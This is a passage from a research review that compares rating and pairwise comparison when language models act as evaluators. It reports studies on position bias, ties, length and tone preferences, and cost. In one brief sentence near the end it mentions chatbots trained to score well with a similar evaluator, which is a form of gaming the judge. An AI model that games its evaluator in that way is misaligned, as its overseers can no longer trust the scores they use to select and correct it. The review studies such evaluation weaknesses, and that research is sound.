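|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog-GRADE | 0.386 | 0.478 | 0.451 | 0.558 |
| DailyDialog-Zhao | 0.624 | 0.629 | 0.700 | 0.707 |
| ConvAI2-GRADE | 0.555 | 0.511 | 0.562 | 0.566 |
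| ConvAI2-USR | 0.583 | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.711 |
| TopicalChat-USR | 0.398 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.722 |
| FED | 0.444 | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.520 |
| Average | 0.498 | 0.585 | 0.618 | 0.631 |

PairEval's clear advantage over DirectEval is in how it spaces the scores. On TopicalChat-USR, DirectEval ordered the replies slightly better, but its Pearson correlation was far lower because it gave most of them nearly the same score. One reply scored 0.99 but ranked 78% of the way down the list. Fitting a monotone curve to human ratings could have spread these scores out without any comparisons.

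PairEval's lead over DirectEval in ranking replies is small and depends on one test set, DailyDialog-GRADE. Without that set, DirectEval would have the higher average Spearman correlation, 0.651 to 0.645. DirectEval also needed only one judgement per reply, compared with six for PairEval.

Adding references also mostly improved the spacing of the scores rather than their order. Going from one reference to three raised the average Pearson correlation from about 0.53 to 0.585, but the Spearman correlation only from 0.629 to 0.631. A single reference ranked the samples almost as well as three because the comparisons gave probabilities. If a better sample always has a higher probability of beating the reference, that probability is enough to rank all the samples.

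The choice of references also mattered little. Taking them from the test set under evaluation raised the average correlations to 0.604 (Pearson) and 0.633 (Spearman). On ConvAI2-USR, comparing each reply with all the others took about 100 times as many comparisons and raised the Spearman correlation from 0.711 to 0.719. Park and colleagues also repeated the scoring 15 times, using a different single reference each time. The correlation's standard deviation was at most 0.011 with the trained evaluator, but up to 0.050 with the untrained one.

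PairEval did much better at detecting replies that had been deliberately spoiled, with an average accuracy of 96.2% against 88.2%. The gap was widest for repetitive replies, at 98.4% against 71.9%. But in this test the evaluator saw the original and the spoiled reply side by side, so the result is not evidence for or against using a pool.

### One anchor against a rating out of 100

In a newer experiment, ratings did better than comparisons with an anchor when both used the same number of judgements. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, scored 15,406 replies to 4,000 prompts in five formats. Three were for single replies: accept or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, and a rating from 0 to 100. The fourth compared each reply with one anchor for its prompt, with five possible verdicts from "much better" to "much worse". The fifth was a small tournament in which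 all the replies to a prompt were compared with one another once.

The language models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B acted as evaluators. The table shows how often the top-scoring reply to a prompt was also a top reply by existing GPT-4 scores. Choosing at random would give 0.357. The second column shows the chance that DeepSeek gives two random replies the same score.

| Format | Equal scores, DeepSeek | Top choice, DeepSeek | Top choice, Qwen | Top choice, Nemotron |
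|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50% | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.481 |
| Rating, 1–5 | 24% | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.483 |
| Rating, 0–100 | 14% | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.537 |
| One anchor | 37% | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.396 |
| Tournament | 7% | 0.544 | 0.536 | 0.378 |

The 0–100 rating ranked first with every evaluator, although it was much coarser than it looks. DeepSeek used only 37 of the 101 possible values, and 99.6% of its ratings were multiples of five. In effect, the scale had about seven equally used levels.

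Fewer ties didn't guarantee a better choice. With DeepSeek, two or more replies tied for the top score on 45% of prompts under the 0–100 rating and on only 23% with the anchor, but the rating still led to better choices.

Tau-b, a common version of Kendall's coefficient, can mislead a developer who repeats this test because it partly excludes tied pairs from its denominator. By tau-b, accept-or-reject was DeepSeek's best format, at 0.548 against 0.515 for the 0–100 rating, even though it left the top score tied on 78% of prompts.

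The experiment tested a weak form of comparison. With one anchor and five possible verdicts, a sample could get only one of five scores, and the judge always saw the sample first. The anchor was also one of the replies under evaluation, usually the second best of four according to GPT-4, so 26% of the judgments compared an anchor with itself. This gave the anchor an unfair advantage when DeepSeek was the judge, because the anchor nearly always drew with itself, while DeepSeek's bias towards the second position counted against every other reply. A pool of separate references, judged in both orders, would avoid these problems but require more comparisons.

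Gondara and colleagues then tested whether the format mattered in practice. They used DeepSeek's scores to select training data, trained 66 small models and had four other evaluators judge the models' answers to 300 new prompts. With half of the prompts kept, models trained on replies selected using the anchor beat those trained on randomly selected replies by 0.049 to 0.093 in win rate, depending on the evaluator. The 0–100 rating beat random selection by 0.038 to 0.091. No format beat another according to more than one evaluator.

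The formats may still differ, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.03 to 0.05. They also selected largely different data. Even with half of the prompts kept, on average only 15% of the replies selected by either of two formats were selected by both.

### Measuring position bias

To measure position bias, Gondara and colleagues had each evaluator judge 500 replies against their anchors in both orders. They recorded each verdict on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favor the reply shown first. Swapping the replies reverses the sign of a real preference but not of a position bias, so the average of the two verdicts is the bias. If the verdict is +1 when a reply comes before its anchor and 0 when it comes after, the bias is +0.5.

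DeepSeek and Qwen both favoured the second position, with an average bias of −0.33 each, while Nemotron favoured the first, with an average bias of +0.89, so no single correction would suit all evaluators.

Comparing a text with itself is a simpler test, but it can miss position bias. Qwen returned a draw in 99.6% of such comparisons and DeepSeek in 95.8%, although both favoured the second position when the texts differed. Only Nemotron's bias was obvious from this test, because it returned a draw in just 42.3% of comparisons.

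The bias distorted the results most in the tournament, where the first-listed reply always appeared first in its comparisons and the last-listed reply always appeared second. On prompts with four replies, DeepSeek picked the last-listed reply as the winner 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron picked the first-listed reply 67.5% of the time. Without a bias, both figures would be about 25%. When each sample is compared with a reference pool and always appears first, a constant bias helps or harms all samples alike, so it mostly changes their scores and not their ranking.

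Judging in both orders can't make an evaluator reliable if it hardly detects quality. After Gondara and colleagues removed the position bias, Nemotron's preferences correlated at only 0.10 with the differences in GPT-4 scores, compared with 0.44 for DeepSeek's.

Training can reduce position bias. With the untrained Llama 2 and one reference, PairEval's Pearson correlation on FED was 0.414 when the sample came first and 0.233 when it came second. After training, the correlations for the two orders differed by at most 0.049 across four test sets.

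### When comparing makes a bias worse

The remaining experiments compared candidates directly, without a pool, so they test the evaluator's comparisons but not the score built from them. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, argue that comparing texts strengthens preferences language models already have, such as for length and an authoritative tone. When two texts are side by side, the evaluator can base its verdict on the most visible difference, even if that difference is unimportant.

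The test used 319 pairs in which one answer looks better but doesn't do what the instruction asked. The 358 ordinary pairs in the table come from another benchmark, RewardBench-Chat. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the evaluator chose the right answer. Each rating is the average of the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, so ratings rarely tie.

| Evaluator | Misleading pairs, rating | Misleading pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, rating | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
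|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

Rating did better on all the misleading pairs, and comparing did better on all the ordinary ones. Both differences were small with GPT-4o, so the choice between rating and comparing may matter less for today's much stronger evaluators. The misleading pairs also don't separate length and tone from other kinds of surface appeal.

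Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a larger difference between comparison and rating when they added irrelevant features that an evaluator likes. These features reversed about 35% of preferences when the evaluator compared answers and 9% when it rated them. Ratings may have been more stable partly because they are coarse, so a small unfair bonus often doesn't move an answer to the next score.

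The evaluators often chose the wrong answer despite correctly describing its weaknesses. Jeong and colleagues found this in 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts whose explanations they read. Their method, PREPAIR, has the evaluator assess each answer alone before comparing the two assessments. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, about the same as with direct ratings. PREPAIR would add little computation in a pool, because the developer can reuse each assessment. Scoring 2,000 replies against 50 references takes 100,000 comparisons, and PREPAIR would add 2,050 assessments.

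### Unstable verdicts on similar answers

Another objection is that comparing produces winners where there is no real difference. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict, and for one pair 56% did. When the same models rated the answers separately, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other.

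Yagubyan treats it as a failure of comparison when a comparison produces a winner but the ratings show no clear gap. In a pool, though, an unstable verdict between equally good texts is harmless, because a sample should win about half its comparisons against references of its own quality. The ratings also weren't precise enough to show whether two texts were equally good, since a single rating had a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

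The study estimates that it takes 11 repetitions for a majority verdict to match the result of 50 repetitions 95% of the time. A developer with a pool doesn't need each verdict to be that stable and would usually do better to compare the sample with 11 different references.

GPT-4o-mini also chose the answer labelled A on 72% of the questions, which Yagubyan attributes to position bias. But GPT-4o-mini had written those answers, so a preference for its own writing could be part of the reason, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

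### The advantage of a visible alternative

Ratings have the opposite weakness of missing differences the evaluator can detect. In *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) built 403 pairs of replies in which one correctly uses what the user said earlier and the other makes a single mistake, such as following an outdated preference. Five evaluators rated the correct reply higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and rated the wrong reply higher in only about 1%. When they compared the replies directly, they picked the correct one 89.0% of the time.

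Breaking the tied ratings at random would give 81%, so comparing was better by about eight percentage points. Liu and colleagues warn that even this advantage depends on seeing the two replies side by side, which makes the mistake stand out. A pool has no reply that matches the sample except for the mistake, and its references may differ from the sample in dozens of ways.

Seeing an alternative may help an evaluator even if it doesn't have to name a winner. In *MENLO* (2025), Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues had eight language models grade replies in 47 language varieties from 1 to 5. When the models graded two replies to the same prompt together instead of one at a time, their grades implied the right win, draw or loss 10.5 to 18.0 percentage points more often. GPT-4.1's share of right outcomes rose from 41.7% to 59.2%. Grading replies one at a time with three graded examples added only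 0.2 points on average. A developer could therefore have the evaluator grade the sample together with each reference in turn, which would also record the size of the difference.

In both of these experiments, the two replies answered the same prompt. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) also tested pairs that answered different messages, as in a pool shared across prompts. It measured how well twelve open-weight models agreed with experts about replies to hateful posts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the coherence of replies to the same post, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.245 when it compared the two directly and 0.353 when it rated each separately and the higher rating won. For replies to different posts, the scores fell to 0.059 and 0.076. Both methods were then barely better than chance, so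 the difficulty wasn't specific to comparing.

Neither format was consistently better across all the models. Four of the twelve couldn't use the rating scale and gave every reply the lowest mark in 47 of their 48 test conditions. A similar failure may explain an extreme result for essays by learners of English, which *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites from earlier work. With Llama 3.1 8B as the evaluator, agreement with human marks was 0.021 for ratings and 0.633 for comparisons.

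### Choosing a method

The developer can first check whether many replies get the same rating. If the evaluator rated like DeepSeek, each of the 2,000 replies would share its rating with about 285 others, and the cut-off for the worst 200 would probably fall within a group of tied replies. The remedy that needs the fewest judgements is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the evaluator gives each one, which still takes one judgement per reply. Averaging several ratings of each reply also helps if those ratings vary. If nearly every reply still gets the same rating, comparing replies with the reference pool is the better option.

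The answer also depends on whether the comparisons are biased. Judging each pair in both orders removes most position bias, but it doesn't remove a judge's preference for longer replies or a confident tone. If the judge has such a preference, asking for a rating directly is usually safer, especially when the replies come from a chatbot trained to score well with a similar evaluator.

Cost can settle the matter when the two methods are about equally accurate:

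| Method | Judgements per reply | For 2,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | 1 | 2,000 |
| Three references, both orders | 6 | 12,000 |
| Average of ten ratings | 10 | 20,000 |
| 50 references, one order | 50 | 100,000 |
| 50 references, both orders | 100 | 200,000 |

None of these experiments compares a pool of 50 with ratings that use the same total compute. The nearest evidence comes from Landesberg, who had evaluators choose the best of four replies. Accounting for the amount of text processed, comparing every pair of replies did worse than rating them directly, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

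A stronger evaluator may be a better use of the money. Landesberg also found that Llama 3.3 70B's ratings achieved 18.6% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while GPT-5.2's achieved 69.4%.

The developer can also combine the methods by rating every reply once and using the pool only for replies near the cut-off. If there are 400 of these, comparing each with 50 references in both orders takes 40,000 comparisons. With the 2,000 ratings, that is about a fifth of the work of comparing every reply with the pool. This works only if the ratings are accurate enough that bad replies aren't rated above the borderline group.
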